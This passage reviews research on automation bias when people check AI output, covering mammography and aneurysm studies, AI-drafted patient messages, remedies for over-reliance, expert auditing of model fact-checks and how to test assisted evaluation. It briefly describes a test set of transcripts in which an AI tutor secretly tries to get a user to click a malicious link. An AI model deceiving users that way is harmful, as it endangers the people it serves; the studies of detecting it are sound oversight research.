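Even very experienced radiologists were right much less often when the suggestion was wrong. But the table compares their accuracy under right and wrong suggestions, so the 37-point gap in the last row is the sum of g and h. With 28 right suggestions and 12 wrong ones, these radiologists averaged about 71% over the 40 mammograms. The suggestions helped them overall if they would have scored 65% alone, but did harm if they would have scored 80%.

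*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, calls this the clearest experimental estimate of automation bias it found, but cautions against applying the figures to practice. The AI was simulated, so the experiment measured how radiologists respond to advice they believe comes from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were also correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the AI.

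*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* describes a smaller experiment that did include unaided readings. Nine readers looked at 20 brain scans with and without AI marks. When a scan had a false mark, inexperienced readers called it normal in 19 of 30 readings without the mark and 7 of 30 with it. Moderately experienced readers fell from 18 to 14, and very experienced readers stayed at 19. So experience seems to help people reject a false flag, though 30 readings per group is very few.

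### Cancers the computer did not mark

Experience may protect reviewers less when the assistant fails to mark something. In *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), 10 readers from the English breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, judged 60 cases without AI and again six weeks later with a commercial AI tool. The researchers chose the cases to include 14 cancers that the tool missed and 14 healthy women it wrongly flagged.

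On the missed cancers, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. Eye-tracking showed that they also fixed their gaze slightly less often on these cases with AI, 0.44 times a second compared with 0.47.

False flags had the opposite effect from the one in the aneurysm experiment. Among the healthy women whom the tool had wrongly flagged, readers correctly cleared 21% without AI and 39% with it. The tool gave each mark a score out of 100, and low scores may have reassured readers. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, a report on the full paper, gives the example of a healthy woman whose images had marks scored 35, 35 and 10. Six of the ten readers marked something suspicious without AI, but only two did with it.

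Readers may instead have called back fewer women in the second round regardless of the marks, which would lower sensitivity and raise specificity, the share of healthy women cleared. Since every reader used the AI second, the design can't fully rule this out. But a 32-point fall is large, and earlier work also suggests that the marks influence readers.

Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of incorrect CAD output on human decision making in mammography*, studied an older computer-aided detection (CAD) program that marked suspicious areas. Twenty readers saw 60 sets of mammograms with the program's marks. Thirty of the sets contained a cancer, and the program had missed 20 of these cancers, marking either nothing or only the wrong place. The readers caught 52% of the cancers. To check whether the cases were simply hard, the researchers gave the same sets, without marks, to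 19 other readers. That group caught significantly more, and the difference was largest for the cancers the program had missed.

Readers weren't assigned to the two groups at random. But 12 of the 20 readers with the marks were radiologists, compared with 6 of the 19 without them, so better qualifications are unlikely to explain why the second group did better. The first group had also used the program before, in a trial where it missed only about a third of the cancers. Alberdi and colleagues built the new set so that it would not be obvious that the program now missed two-thirds. A reviewer could face the same situation when an assistant that worked well on drug reports starts checking reports on medical devices.

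A later analysis by Povyakalo and colleagues, cited by Roy and colleagues, found that CAD raised sensitivity by 1.6 percentage points among the least discriminating readers and lowered it by 14.5 points among the six most discriminating. An average over all readers would hide both effects. This pattern is the reverse of the one with false flags. One plausible reason is that strong readers can recognise a false flag, but lose more by searching less because they would have found more on their own.

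Focusing on the marked areas can also be useful. In a 2025 study described in a press release from the RSNA, a radiology society, 12 radiologists read examinations from 150 women, half of whom had breast cancer. The radiologists were more accurate overall with AI, with no evidence of a change in average reading time. According to AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo*, they spent more time on the areas the AI had marked and less on the rest of the breast. This helps when the marks are right, but it takes attention away from any cancer the AI has missed.

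### Doctors checking text

There is less evidence about text. *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care* (Biro et al., 2025) is the study of AI-drafted messages mentioned earlier, in which 20 physicians caught only about a quarter to a third of the planted errors. They also sent 35–45% of the faulty drafts without changing a word.

This experiment shows how people read fluent machine-written text with no marks on it, which is how the unmarked parts of a report appear to a reviewer. It can't show deference to flags, because no assistant flagged anything. The messages were short and the physicians were about to send them to patients, so reviewers would probably do worse with a long report.

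Interviews with doctors who use AI to write up their consultations suggest that some know they check too little. In *Implementation Evaluation of an AI Scribing Tool in the Ambulatory Setting*, most said they trusted the tool but verified its notes, while others admitted they probably trusted it too much. One assumed the notes were accurate even for consultations in languages the doctor did not speak. Several of the more suspicious doctors complained that checking took up the time the tool was supposed to save.

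### How far do mammograms resemble long texts?

Someone reading a mammogram and someone checking a report are both looking for a few faults in a lot of normal material, and in both tasks a mark draws attention to one place and away from others. The two kinds of mistake should therefore occur in both tasks, but probably in different proportions.

False flags may do less harm in text than in mammograms, at least when they are easy to check. A reviewer can see whether pages 2 and 11 give the same number, but a radiologist who doubts a mark may need a biopsy to settle it. Other research that Roy and colleagues cite found more automation bias on tasks where verification is more complex. Zouhar and colleagues found little automation bias in translation, where the source is shown next to each short sentence. A flag such as "this conclusion overstates the evidence" is more like a mark on a mammogram,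 because the reviewer has nothing simple to look up.

Unmarked faults are probably a bigger problem in text than in medical images. Reviewers can save an hour by skipping the unmarked pages of a long report, whereas a case with no marks took a median of only 25 seconds in the study by Taib and colleagues. Content missing from a text also appears nowhere on the page, while a cancer the AI missed is at least visible in the image. Even with a list of critiques, reviewers in the study by Saunders and colleagues missed the intended flaw more than half the time.

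*Augmentation or erosion?* also raises the concern that fluent, confident language may make people trust advice more than it deserves. None of the medical studies it found had tested this directly. In the text experiments that compared explanations with bare answers, explanations led people to accept more wrong answers in some cases but not in others. The mammography percentages are therefore a reason to test for automation bias in text, but they can't replace those tests.

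### Four reviewers and one critique

In the small peer-review trial, four people rated a paper based on the same AI critique, and their scores were much closer together than the original reviewers' scores. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* suggests that the long shared list of strengths and weaknesses may have pulled everyone towards the borderline, so the closer scores are not clearly direct evidence of deference to a text assistant.

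However, the researchers chose this paper partly because its original reviewers disagreed unusually strongly, so four new reviewers would probably have disagreed less even without a critique. No comparison group rated the paper without the critique, and two of the four reviewers never consulted the paper, so they had little besides the critique to go on. There is also no correct score to judge either group against. The trial is worth repeating with many papers and a control group, but it is not evidence that critiques make reviewers worse.

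### The price of a remedy

Most remedies for over-reliance make reviewers less willing to follow the assistant, which reduces the loss from wrong flags (h) but usually also reduces the gain from right ones (g). For example, a remedy might cut the loss from 30 points to 15 and the gain from 10 points to 6.

| Assistant right in | Net effect without the remedy | Net effect with it |
|---|---|---|
| 60% of cases | −6.0 | −2.4 |
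| 70% of cases | −2.0 | −0.3 |
| 90% of cases | +6.0 | +3.9 |

With these numbers, the remedy is worthwhile only if the assistant is right in less than about 79% of cases. Above that, the reviewer loses more by rejecting good flags than they gain by rejecting bad ones. The extra time is another drawback. A designer who reports only that a remedy reduced over-reliance leaves out how many more good flags it led reviewers to reject.

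### Judging before seeing the flags

The simplest remedy is to show reviewers the flags only after they have recorded a judgement. Kunar tested this with young adults who had no training in reading mammograms, and one in ten of the images contained a cancer. In one experiment, participants saw the computer's marks either immediately or only after searching the image themselves. Searching first reduced missed cancers overall without increasing false alarms.

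This is encouraging for reviewing text, with two reservations. The cancers were recognisable to anyone who looked straight at them, so the result applies best to faults that are obvious once seen. People may also search less carefully if they know that help is coming. Kunar cites an eye-tracking study by Du-Crow and colleagues in which people who expected marks looked at less of the image on their first pass than people who were never going to see any.

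Telling reviewers to read the text before looking at the flags is not enough. In the study by Alberdi and colleagues, readers were told to examine the films as usual before turning to the computer's output, but they still missed far more of the unmarked cancers than readers who worked without that output. An interface can enforce the order by hiding the flags until the reviewer has submitted a first score and a list of faults.

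People can still follow bad advice after making a first judgement. In a study from Milan that AuntMinnieEurope's *Women's Imaging Insider* describes, radiologists followed deliberately wrong AI recommendations in about a third of cases. But recording the first judgement lets a designer see when reviewers change their minds. If a reviewer scores the drug report 80, sees the flags and lowers the score to 50, someone can check whether the flags that caused the change were right.

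Judging first is one example of cognitive forcing, which means interrupting people so that they think before they accept a suggestion. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) compared three versions of it with ordinary AI explanations, using a task in which 199 participants replaced ingredients in meals. The three versions made people decide before seeing the AI's suggestion, wait for it, or ask for it. Together, they reduced over-reliance compared with explanations shown straight away, but did not eliminate it.

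Participants tended to dislike the designs that worked best. The benefit was also greater for people who enjoy effortful thinking, so forcing may be least helpful to the reviewers who need it most. Optional help can also go unused. In Kunar's other experiment, participants who could choose whether to see the marks did so in only 34% of trials.

Judging a long text before seeing its flags takes considerable time. If a report takes an hour to read and its flags take ten minutes to check, judging first takes 70 minutes, while checking only the flags takes ten. A reviewer could instead judge one chapter at a time, seeing each chapter's flags before starting the next and any flags about contradictions between chapters at the end. They wouldn't have to reread the whole report to place each flag, but they might search the later chapters less carefully after seeing how many flags the first one had.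 Nobody seems to have tested this approach on long reports.

### Making flags cheap to check

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) argues that people weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against what they stand to gain. In the experiments, people solved mazes with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Explanations reduced over-reliance when the maze was hard and the explanation made the answer much easier to check. Explanations helped little when checking was already easy or the explanation was hard to follow. Higher rewards for correct answers also reduced over-reliance.

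The same reasoning explains why reviewers stop checking a good assistant's flags. Suppose a reviewer who accepts a wrong flag spends five minutes correcting the error later. If 10% of flags are wrong, accepting one unchecked adds 30 seconds of correction on average, so checking saves time only if it takes less than that. If 2% are wrong, checking has to take less than 6 seconds. A link that opens the trial paper at the right line might bring a check under 30 seconds, but hardly anything brings it under 6. The organisation that uses the score may lose far more from an error than the reviewer does, so it would want checks that the reviewer has no personal reason to make.

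Higher pay can narrow this gap, but it did not stop people from following wrong verdicts in the DeepMind study. Quick checks can also mislead when the line that settles the question is elsewhere in the text, as with the character Hope in *STORYSUMM*. Making flags easier to check does not help reviewers find faults that were never flagged. It may even lead them to miss more of those faults if they come to think of the job as working through a list.

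### Warnings and known error rates

It is easy to tell reviewers how often the assistant is wrong, but a mild statement may have no effect. *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection* describes three experiments. In the first, telling participants beforehand about the benefits or drawbacks of the computer's marks made no difference. A stronger warning with fuller instructions reduced over-reliance in the second experiment, and again in the third, where cancers were rarer.

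General warnings have worked less well with text. The assisted groups in the DeepMind study knew that the help might mislead them, and some also saw a low confidence figure, but they still followed wrong verdicts.

A warning should cover both false flags and missed problems. Before the trial that preceded their study, the readers in Alberdi's first group had learned how often the program marks an image and had seen examples of its inappropriate marks. That prepared them for false flags, but the trouble came from cancers the program hadn't marked. For the drug report, a useful warning might be: "About three in ten flags on numbers are wrong. The assistant fails to flag most omissions, so check for dropouts and side effects yourself." The second sentence gives the reviewer a specific task, unlike "AI can make mistakes." The error rates have to come from texts like the ones under review, and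 they need updating whenever the assistant changes.

### Requiring a reason

Requiring a reason for each decision keeps reviewers from clicking through a list without reading it, but they can still give reasons for wrong decisions. The annotators in *STORYSUMM* who worked from GPT-4's list had to explain each decision, and they still rejected many good summaries. The requirement may have prevented some other mistakes, but *STORYSUMM* did not compare these annotators with any who gave no reasons.

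Accepting a flag should take as much effort as rejecting it. In the experiment by Beck and colleagues, people who had to supply a correct figure whenever they rejected one accepted more wrong figures. If reviewers must give a reason only when they overrule the assistant, agreeing becomes the easy option. Requiring a reason only when they agree would encourage them to reject good flags. One workable rule is to require the quotation that settles the matter in either case, so that reviewers have to look at the text. At a minute per flag, this would add 40 minutes to a list of 40 flags, so it may be sensible to require quotations only for flags that would change the score.

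In *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, Pesapane recommends a version that takes less work, in which radiologists write one line each time they reject the AI's reading or accept it over their own. After a year, the log would show where the tool fails on their own patients. This is a radiologist's opinion, not a tested method, and the log would miss every case in which the radiologist and the AI made the same mistake. It would still help a review team discover, for example, that most of the flags they reject are about trial names.

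### Practice with wrong flags

The first few flags a reviewer sees may set how much they trust the rest. Dratsch and colleagues opened with ten correct suggestions, as product demonstrations also tend to do. Practice that includes wrong flags should make reviewers more cautious. In Zouhar and colleagues' translation study, reviewers kept fewer of the assistant's marks just after encountering an error it had missed. This suggests that people adjust quickly, but it doesn't show whether they rejected the right marks or how long their caution lasted.

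A practice set for the drug report could show the correct answer after each item and include correct flags, false flags, and unflagged faults. Without the unflagged faults, practice teaches people to doubt the assistant's flags but gives them no reason to read what it left unflagged. If half the practice flags are wrong but only a tenth of the flags in actual work are, reviewers will start work too suspicious and reject good flags. Practice with realistic proportions takes longer, because a reviewer would need about 50 flags to meet five wrong ones.

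### Reading a random unmarked section

The remaining remedy directly addresses unflagged faults. The interface picks a few unmarked pages at random and prompts the reviewer to read them closely and report anything wrong. The reviewer can't predict which pages will be picked, so they can't assume that the assistant has already checked them.

Checking a random sample of unflagged pages is a weak safeguard for any one report. Suppose 30 pages have no flags, three of them contain one fault each, and the reviewer reads five at random. There is about a 43% chance that the sample includes a faulty page. If the reviewer notices half of the faults on the pages they read, the chance of finding any falls to about 23%. Even if they read all 30 pages, they would find only 1.5 of the three faults on average.

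The method is more useful over many reports. Across 50 reports like this one, reviewers would read 250 random pages and find about 12 faults that the assistant had missed. If 9 of the 12 were omitted side effects or dropouts, the team would know what to look for in every report, and a short targeted search would help more than reading more random pages. Random pages would still reveal only faults that people can notice on a single page.

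## Choosing what a person must check, and settling disputes

Reading random pages shows what an assistant tends to miss, but it is a poor way to spend most of a reviewer's time on a single report. If the drug report contains 300 claims and each takes five minutes to check, checking them all takes 25 hours. In a pilot with research reports on specialist topics, Huang and colleagues found that one hard claim could take hours to check and that annotators' performance declined over long sessions. So somebody has to decide which claims a person will check.

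The reviewer could check the claims that are most important or most likely to be wrong, those the assistant is unsure about, or those on which a person and a model disagree. In one small study, having experts rule on disagreements greatly raised their accuracy. Giving people only the cases a model is unsure about has usually improved little on the model alone, partly because people also find many of those cases hard.

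### Choosing by importance and risk

Huang and colleagues select claims by both importance and risk. They rate importance from 1, for an irrelevant sentence, to 5, for a claim the report's main conclusion depends on. In their example, 40% of the checks go to level 5, 35% to level 4, 20% to level 3, 5% to level 2 and none to level 1. A reviewer with time for 40 checks on the drug report would therefore check 16 claims at level 5, 14 at level 4, 8 at level 3 and 2 at level 2.

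Within each level a program picks claims at random, but gives extra weight to those that an automatic fact-checker has called unsupported or doubtful. The chance that claim j comes up on the next draw is

w(j) / (total weight of the claims still available at that level),

where w is 1 for a claim the fact-checker supports and some larger number for a doubtful one. Suppose level 5 has 30 claims, five of them doubtful, and doubtful claims have a weight of 3. The total weight is 25 + 15 = 40, so each doubtful claim has a 7.5% chance of coming up first and each of the others has a 2.5% chance. Claims that the fact-checker wrongly approved can therefore still reach the reviewer, which wouldn't happen if the program just took the most doubtful ones.

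The sample deliberately includes a larger share of doubtful claims than the whole report, so its error rate will usually be higher. More importantly, checking claims selected from the report can't reveal what the report leaves out, so the reviewer still needs to search separately for missing content.

### Experts rule on a model's objections

The 60.8% accuracy of unaided specialists, mentioned at the start, comes from the first stage of the study by Huang and colleagues. The specialists were PhD students, each with at least one first-author paper in the relevant field. Each wrote six research questions, had AI research systems write reports on them, and picked the three reports they felt most confident checking. The test set has 15 reports, which implies only about five specialists.

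The experts labelled 621 sentences as supported by the literature, contradicted by it or inconclusive. These included 143 hidden test claims with known answers. The researchers had made 120 of them false by altering real sentences, for example by swapping the findings of two papers or changing "about one per 1,000" bacterial cells to one in 300. The other 23 were narrow claims that the researchers had confirmed against the cited source. The experts knew that there were hidden tests and that their full pay depended on passing them.

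In each of three more rounds, a model checked the claims and had to submit its own verdict, with evidence, wherever it disagreed with the current label. The expert compared this with the existing label and the reasons for it, and changed the label only if the model's case was stronger. The experts did not know how good the models were, and the researchers told them that both sides made mistakes.

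| Round | Model that challenged the labels | Claims needing expert work | Share of expert time | Accuracy on hidden claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 621 | 65.5% | 60.8% |
| 1 | GPT-4.1 in a general-purpose agent | 361 | 21.1% | 80.4% |
| 2 | GPT-4.1 in the researchers' own fact-checking agent | 247 | 7.7% | 85.3% |
| 3 | GPT-5 in the same fact-checking agent | 182 | 5.7% | 90.9% |

The paper also breaks down the hidden claims by who was right before and after an expert's ruling. The totals match round 1.

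| Expert at first | Model | Expert afterwards | Share of hidden claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | 22.4% |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 5.6% |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 13.3% |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 2.8% |
| Right | Right | Right | 44.8% |
| Right | Right | Wrong | 0.0% |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | 0.0% |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 11.2% |

Across all the rows, the model was right on 72.8% of the claims, so experts who always gave in to it would have got the same score. The actual experts scored about 80% because they accepted four-fifths of its correct objections and rejected slightly more than four-fifths of its wrong ones. Most of the people in the experiments on verdicts and explanations were much worse at telling when the model was right. The experts here knew the subject, had already committed to an answer, and had to compare two sets of reasons. Any of these three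 conditions could have helped them.

### Do experts audit better than they label?

Huang and colleagues conclude that experts are much more reliable as auditors than as one-shot labellers. But by the last round the experts had also seen evidence from three models and returned to some claims several times, which could also have contributed to the rise from 60.8% to 90.9%.

People may improve their judgments just by taking a second look. Riley's translators found many more errors by revising their own marks. No group of experts in the DeepFact study rechecked its own labels without a model, so nobody knows how much of the 20-point jump in round 1 a second look alone would have produced.

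The models' evidence clearly mattered, and it may matter more than who makes the final decision. When the researchers had one model audit another's verdicts, the final verdicts were more accurate than the audited model's own in every pairing. A weaker model auditing a stronger one did about as well as a stronger model auditing a weaker one, which suggests that much of the gain comes from combining two sets of evidence.

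The experts' lead over the model, about 8 points in round 1, also may not have lasted. The GPT-5 agent from round 3 scored 87.2% on the whole test set, while the experts scored 90.9% on the hidden claims. The comparison is rough because the two figures cover different claims and the agent's score depends on labels it had helped revise.

Then there is the mix of hidden claims. With 120 false claims out of 143, a reviewer who marked everything "unsupported" would score 83.9%, which is better than the experts did after round 1. Only 27% of the unaltered claims in the test set were unsupported. Three imaginary experts show how much this matters:

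| Imaginary expert | False claims caught | True claims accepted | Score on hidden claims (84% false) | Score on ordinary claims (27% false) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting | 55% | 90% | 61% | 81% |
| Careful | 91% | 90% | 91% | 90% |
| Suspicious | 99% | 50% | 91% | 63% |

The careful and suspicious experts get the same score on the hidden claims, though the suspicious one would judge a real report badly. The labels on the ordinary claims show that the experts did not reach 90.9% just by becoming more suspicious. Someone who accepts only half of the true claims could accept at most about half of the ordinary claims, but the experts accepted 73% of them in their final labels.

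The mix of true and false claims probably made the unaided experts look less accurate than they were. An expert who accepts 90% of true claims and catches 55% of false ones would label 61% of the hidden claims correctly, but about 81% of ordinary ones. The experts' 60.8% accuracy is therefore better evidence that they miss many subtle errors than that they mislabel 39% of a typical report.

The study gives good reason to think that experts judge better with a model's evidence than without it, and that they judged better than the model in round 1. It doesn't show that having experts rule on disputes works better than giving them the same evidence in another way, such as before they choose their first label.

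### What disputes cost, and what they miss

The three rounds of disputes took only about half as much expert time as the first round of labelling. But an expert must judge each claim before it can be disputed, so this procedure improves the labels without saving the work of making them. The whole benchmark, which also includes 323 computer-science claims, took more than 400 hours. That may be reasonable for a test set that many people will use, but hardly for scoring one drug report. For a single report, it would take less expert time to have two models check every claim and send a person only those on which the models' verdicts differ. The study did not test this with human auditors.

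Experts don't have to settle every dispute. The researchers recalculated the results as if experts had ruled on only a random share of the disputes in each round. After three rounds, accuracy was 76.2% when experts ruled on a quarter of the disputes, 85.3% with half and 89.5% with three-quarters, compared with 90.9% when they ruled on all of them.

When the expert and the model make the same mistake, there is no dispute to settle. In round 1 this happened on 11.2% of the hidden claims, so even perfect rulings would have produced only 88.8% accuracy. The final accuracy was higher, at 90.9%, so later models must have given different answers on some of the claims that the expert and the first model both got wrong. A reviewer who runs only one model can't find these shared mistakes through disputes.

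Labels revised in this way can also drift towards the challenging models' verdicts. Huang and colleagues plan to keep testing with hidden claims and to have experts recheck the labels after more than about 5% of them have changed. Still, when a strong model disagrees with an existing human label, the label is often wrong. In ExpertQA, an older set of answers that experts had labelled for accuracy, specialists rejudged 30 of the claims on which the GPT-4.1 fact-checking agent and the label disagreed. Without seeing either verdict, they agreed with the agent on 28.

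### Giving people what the model is unsure about

It seems natural to let the model judge what it is confident about and have people judge the rest. This worked fairly well for the doubtful sentences in the DeepMind study. Xu and colleagues tested it on a much wider range of tasks, using 1,886 questions from nine sources. The questions covered specialist knowledge, web searches, long passages, and transcripts in which an AI assistant might be deceiving its user.

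GPT-5-mini answered each question 20 times. The researchers took its most common answer and adjusted its stated confidence to match its real accuracy. At least three members of the public also answered each question. After dropping one source that was too easy for the model, the researchers used 40% of the remaining questions to choose confidence cut-offs and tested them on the other 952.

The model alone got 68.9% right, and people got 49.9% by majority vote. The best combination got 69.3%, about four more questions out of 952 than the model alone. The study was far too small for anyone to tell that difference from chance.

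People were right where the model was wrong on only 8.9% of the questions, so even a perfect method of choosing between their answers would have reached only about 78% accuracy. The combination achieved almost none of this possible gain. A confidence cut-off has to find questions that the model gets wrong but people get right, and the model's confidence can at best help identify the ones it gets wrong. On the deception transcripts it didn't do even that, because the model was about as confident in its wrong answers as in its right ones.

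The type of question might be a better guide than confidence. People beat the model on 12 web-search questions, each of which needed only one simple lookup, while the model did better when it had to combine several facts. A designer could use this pattern to decide which questions to give people, but Xu and colleagues did not test such a rule.

They did test two kinds of help on questions where the model had low confidence. In one, people saw the model's two likeliest answers with a short explanation of each. On the 122 test questions, this raised individual accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the model's 37.7%. Nearly all of the reliable gain came from questions that the model had answered correctly:

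| Model's own answer | Unaided people | People shown two candidate answers |
|---|---|---|
| Right (46 questions) | 43.5% | 60.9% |
| Wrong (76 questions) | 19.3% | 24.6% |

The rise in the second row could easily be chance. People adopted the model's suggestion 77% of the time when it was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong. So they reached the model's level mostly by copying it, which doesn't help much when people are meant to catch the model's mistakes. When the researchers combined people's answers by majority vote, the overall gain shrank from 10 points to 3.

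In the other kind of help, the model broke each question into smaller ones, and people answered only the ones it was unsure about. This produced a wrong answer for all 17 deception transcripts in the test. In one transcript, an AI tutor was secretly trying to get the user to click a malicious link, but the model split the task into ten questions about gardening, so neither the model nor the person considered whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously. Similarly, if a program splits the drug report into 300 claims and gives the reviewer the 40 most doubtful, nobody may ask whether the report as a whole is misleading.

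### Results on long passages

Answering the long-passage questions was the task closest to judging a long report. These were hard questions from QuALITY, the dataset that the debate experiments used, but here people could read the passage. On the 180 test questions, people got 61.1% right by majority vote and the model got 80.6%. Every method Xu and colleagues tried for combining the majority answers with the model's also got 80.6%.

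People did no better than the model even on the questions where it was least sure, though the test had only 16 of these. Unaided people got 6 right, people shown the two candidate answers got 9, and the model alone got 10. But people and the model often went wrong on different questions. On 14 of the 16, at least one of the model and the assisted people had the right answer, and the difficulty was knowing which to believe when they disagreed.

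The researchers also looked at how people used the suggestions on all 30 low-confidence passage questions, including those set aside for choosing cut-offs. On 10 questions, a correct suggestion led the majority to the right answer. On 7, the majority answered wrongly even though the right answer was on the screen. On just one, wrong suggestions led people away from an answer the unaided group had got right.

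Under-reliance seems to have been the more common problem with long passages. A candidate answer gave people something specific to look for in a long text, but some had apparently formed an opinion on their first reading and kept it. Asking reviewers to record a judgement before they see any flags may make them more attached to that judgement.

### When assistance adds almost nothing

*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) worked out which cases a model should settle, then tested the answer in a second experiment. Participants judged whether single sentences based on Wikipedia were true or false, and could search the web. GPT-4o, without web access, estimated the probability that each sentence was true. The researchers adjusted these estimates to match how often the sentences were true, so that, for example, about 70% of sentences given a probability of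 70% were true.

In the first experiment, 1,501 people saw these probabilities and judged 30 sentences each. This gave the researchers V(x), the share of sentences people judge correctly when the model gives a probability of x. A model that decides alone is right with probability x if it answers "true" and 1 − x if it answers "false". A person should therefore get the sentence only if

V(x) > max(x, 1 − x).

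People should decide when the model's probability is between 33% and 69%, and the model should decide outside that range. For example, people were right about 64% of the time when the model's probability was 57%, so they should decide there, but they were right about 79% of the time when it was 81%, so the model should decide there.

A second experiment with 2,000 new people compared several arrangements:

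| Who decides | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People, without the model's probability | 68.9% |
| People, with the probability | 72.3% |
| The model (calculated) | 73.3% |
| The model when confident, otherwise people without the probability | 74.7% |
| The model when confident, otherwise people with the probability | 74.9% |

Seeing the model's probability helped people by about 3.5 points when they had to judge every sentence. When the model had already settled the cases it was confident about, seeing it helped by 0.2 points, which could be chance. This makes sense because people were left with the sentences the model was unsure about, and learning that a sentence is 57% likely to be true hardly changes anyone's mind.

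However, the only help reviewers got in this experiment was a confidence figure. An assistant that can't decide whether "420" is right can still find the enrolment line in the trial paper, and the reviewer may understand that line better than the assistant did. In the DeepMind study, quotations helped new reviewers but not practised ones. The result is therefore a good argument against showing reviewers a confidence figure alone, but a much weaker argument against showing them evidence.

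People who saw the probability still did slightly worse than the model alone. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this mainly to people's overconfidence in what they had found out themselves. Of the sentences that participants in the first experiment rated as certainly false, 29% were true. The researchers estimate that correcting this overconfidence would add 1.7 points, while correcting people's tendency to give the model too little weight would add only 0.1.

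A 2026 revision of the paper estimates the results of using GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model, with web access. It assumes that people would respond to a given probability as they did before. Sol alone would get 86.4% right, and the best division of work between Sol and people would get 86.7%, with 13.9% of the sentences still going to people. If people made every decision while seeing Sol's probability, accuracy would fall to 83.0%.

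These figures probably understate how good Sol is. The researchers examined 20 of its apparent errors and found that 12 came from people's wrong or ambiguous labels in the dataset. Labelers also caused some of the disagreement in ExpertQA.

### Why keep a human decision?

On those estimates, requiring a person to decide every sentence lowers accuracy by 3.4 points. Agarwal and colleagues note that society may still prefer people to make the final decision in some settings, possibly including fact-checking, and they work out the best design for that case too. Xu and colleagues give reasons for involving people that have more to do with the models' limitations. A model that checks other models may miss the same errors they do, or be misled by text written to deceive it. People are also needed to judge whether a system is doing what people want, especially in unfamiliar situations.

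These reasons support different arrangements. If the aim is to have someone answerable for the drug report's score, the reviewer can set that score without personally checking all 300 claims. But the assistant then decides some of the claims, and the reviewer should be able to see which ones.

If shared blind spots are a concern, the reviewer should also check some of the model's confident verdicts, because checking only the uncertain ones would miss its confident errors. In the DeepMind study, about 8% of the assistant's confident verdicts were wrong. At that rate, a random sample of 20 would include at least one error about 80% of the time, and the reviewer could use the kinds of errors found to decide where else to look. Questions of judgement, such as whether the report plays down the side effects, should go to the reviewer however confident the model is.

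People are also needed because a confidence cut-off works only while the model's confidence matches its accuracy on the texts under review, and checking this requires claims that people have labelled independently. A cut-off chosen for Wikipedia sentences could be badly wrong for drug trials. Huang and colleagues expect models to do most of the later auditing of their benchmark, but still plan to bring experts back to check the results.

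A reviewer with time to check 60 claims in the drug report could reasonably start by choosing 40 by importance and risk and drawing the other 20 at random from those the assistant is confident about. The reviewer would search for missing content separately. None of these studies compared this split with others, so the reviewer should adjust it after seeing which group contains more errors in the first few reports.

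## Testing an assisted evaluation before relying on it

Flags, quotations and shared checking help more with some texts, assistants and reviewers than with others, so a team can't safely rely on another team's results, but it can run its own trial. The examples below follow a team that scores drug reports and wants to know whether to show its reviewers an assistant's flags.

### Three conditions, one reading each

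The trial needs three conditions on the same reports: reviewers alone, the assistant alone, and reviewers with the assistant's flags. *Beyond "AI Helps Humans"* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) reanalysed six clinical settings and found that in all six, clinicians with a model did better than clinicians alone but worse than the model alone. Without the model-only condition, all six would have looked like successes. To get a final judgement from the assistant alone, the team can accept all its flags and apply a fixed rule, such as failing any report with a major flag. The team may still want a person to decide, but it should know how much accuracy it would lose by doing so.

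Reviewers should judge every report both with and without flags, but no reviewer should judge the same report twice. Suppose the team has 40 reports and splits them into sets A and B. Half the reviewers judge set A with flags and set B without, and the other half do the reverse. Half of each group should start with the flagged reports, so that practice and tiredness don't favour one condition.

Radiology trials often have each reader read every case with and without assistance, with a break in between, which was a month in *Assistive AI in Lung Cancer Screening*. That seems riskier with reports, because a reviewer who has noticed that page 11 contradicts page 2 may well remember it. Splitting the reports into sets has a weakness too, because reviewers who have seen flags about patient counts may start checking patient counts on the unflagged reports, which would make the assistant look less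 useful than it is. Having each reviewer work only with or only without the assistant avoids this but requires more reviewers.

For each report, the team records the time taken, the real faults found, the false faults accepted and the final score. Some reports should contain no planted fault, or the trial can't show how often flags lead people to fail a good report. The lung-screening readers knew that the set contained extra cancers but not how many, and reviewers could likewise be told that the set contains planted faults but not how many.

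The flags have to include both kinds of mistake. If the real assistant makes too few mistakes for a useful test, the team can delete some correct flags and add false ones. In *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, a study of chest X-rays, researchers placed every "AI" mark by hand so that the marks had exactly 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity. For text, the best false flags are ones the assistant has raised on similar passages, because people reject random ones too easily.

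Adding extra assistant mistakes to a trial changes the average result, so the results need to be reweighted to match how often the assistant makes mistakes in normal use. Suppose reviewers find 70% of the faults the assistant flagged and 20% of those it missed. If the trial has equal numbers of flagged and missed faults, reviewers find 45% overall. If the assistant normally flags 70% of faults, reviewers should find 0.7 × 70% + 0.3 × 20% = 55% in practice.

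### Making planted errors

The errors planted in a test should be of kinds that occur in real texts. Before planting any errors, Iwamoto, Omura and Ishihara (2026) sorted 234 published corrections from the Japanese newspaper Nikkei in *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text*. They found 121 wrong words, 79 wrong numbers and 30 errors that involved a whole phrase. Some kinds, such as wrong units, were rare in existing collections of model errors. Models may also make kinds of errors that are rare in human writing, so a team that judges machine-written reports should start from faults in past reports by the same model.

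How an error is planted determines what it tests. If the team changes 240 to 420 only on page 11, a careful reader can spot the contradiction within the report. Changing the number everywhere, as Iwamoto and colleagues did with their replacements, keeps the report consistent, so a reader can find the error only by checking the trial paper. To plant an omission, the team has to delete the dropout figure and every restatement of it. A specialist usually has to write a fault of judgement, such as a conclusion that plays down the side effects.

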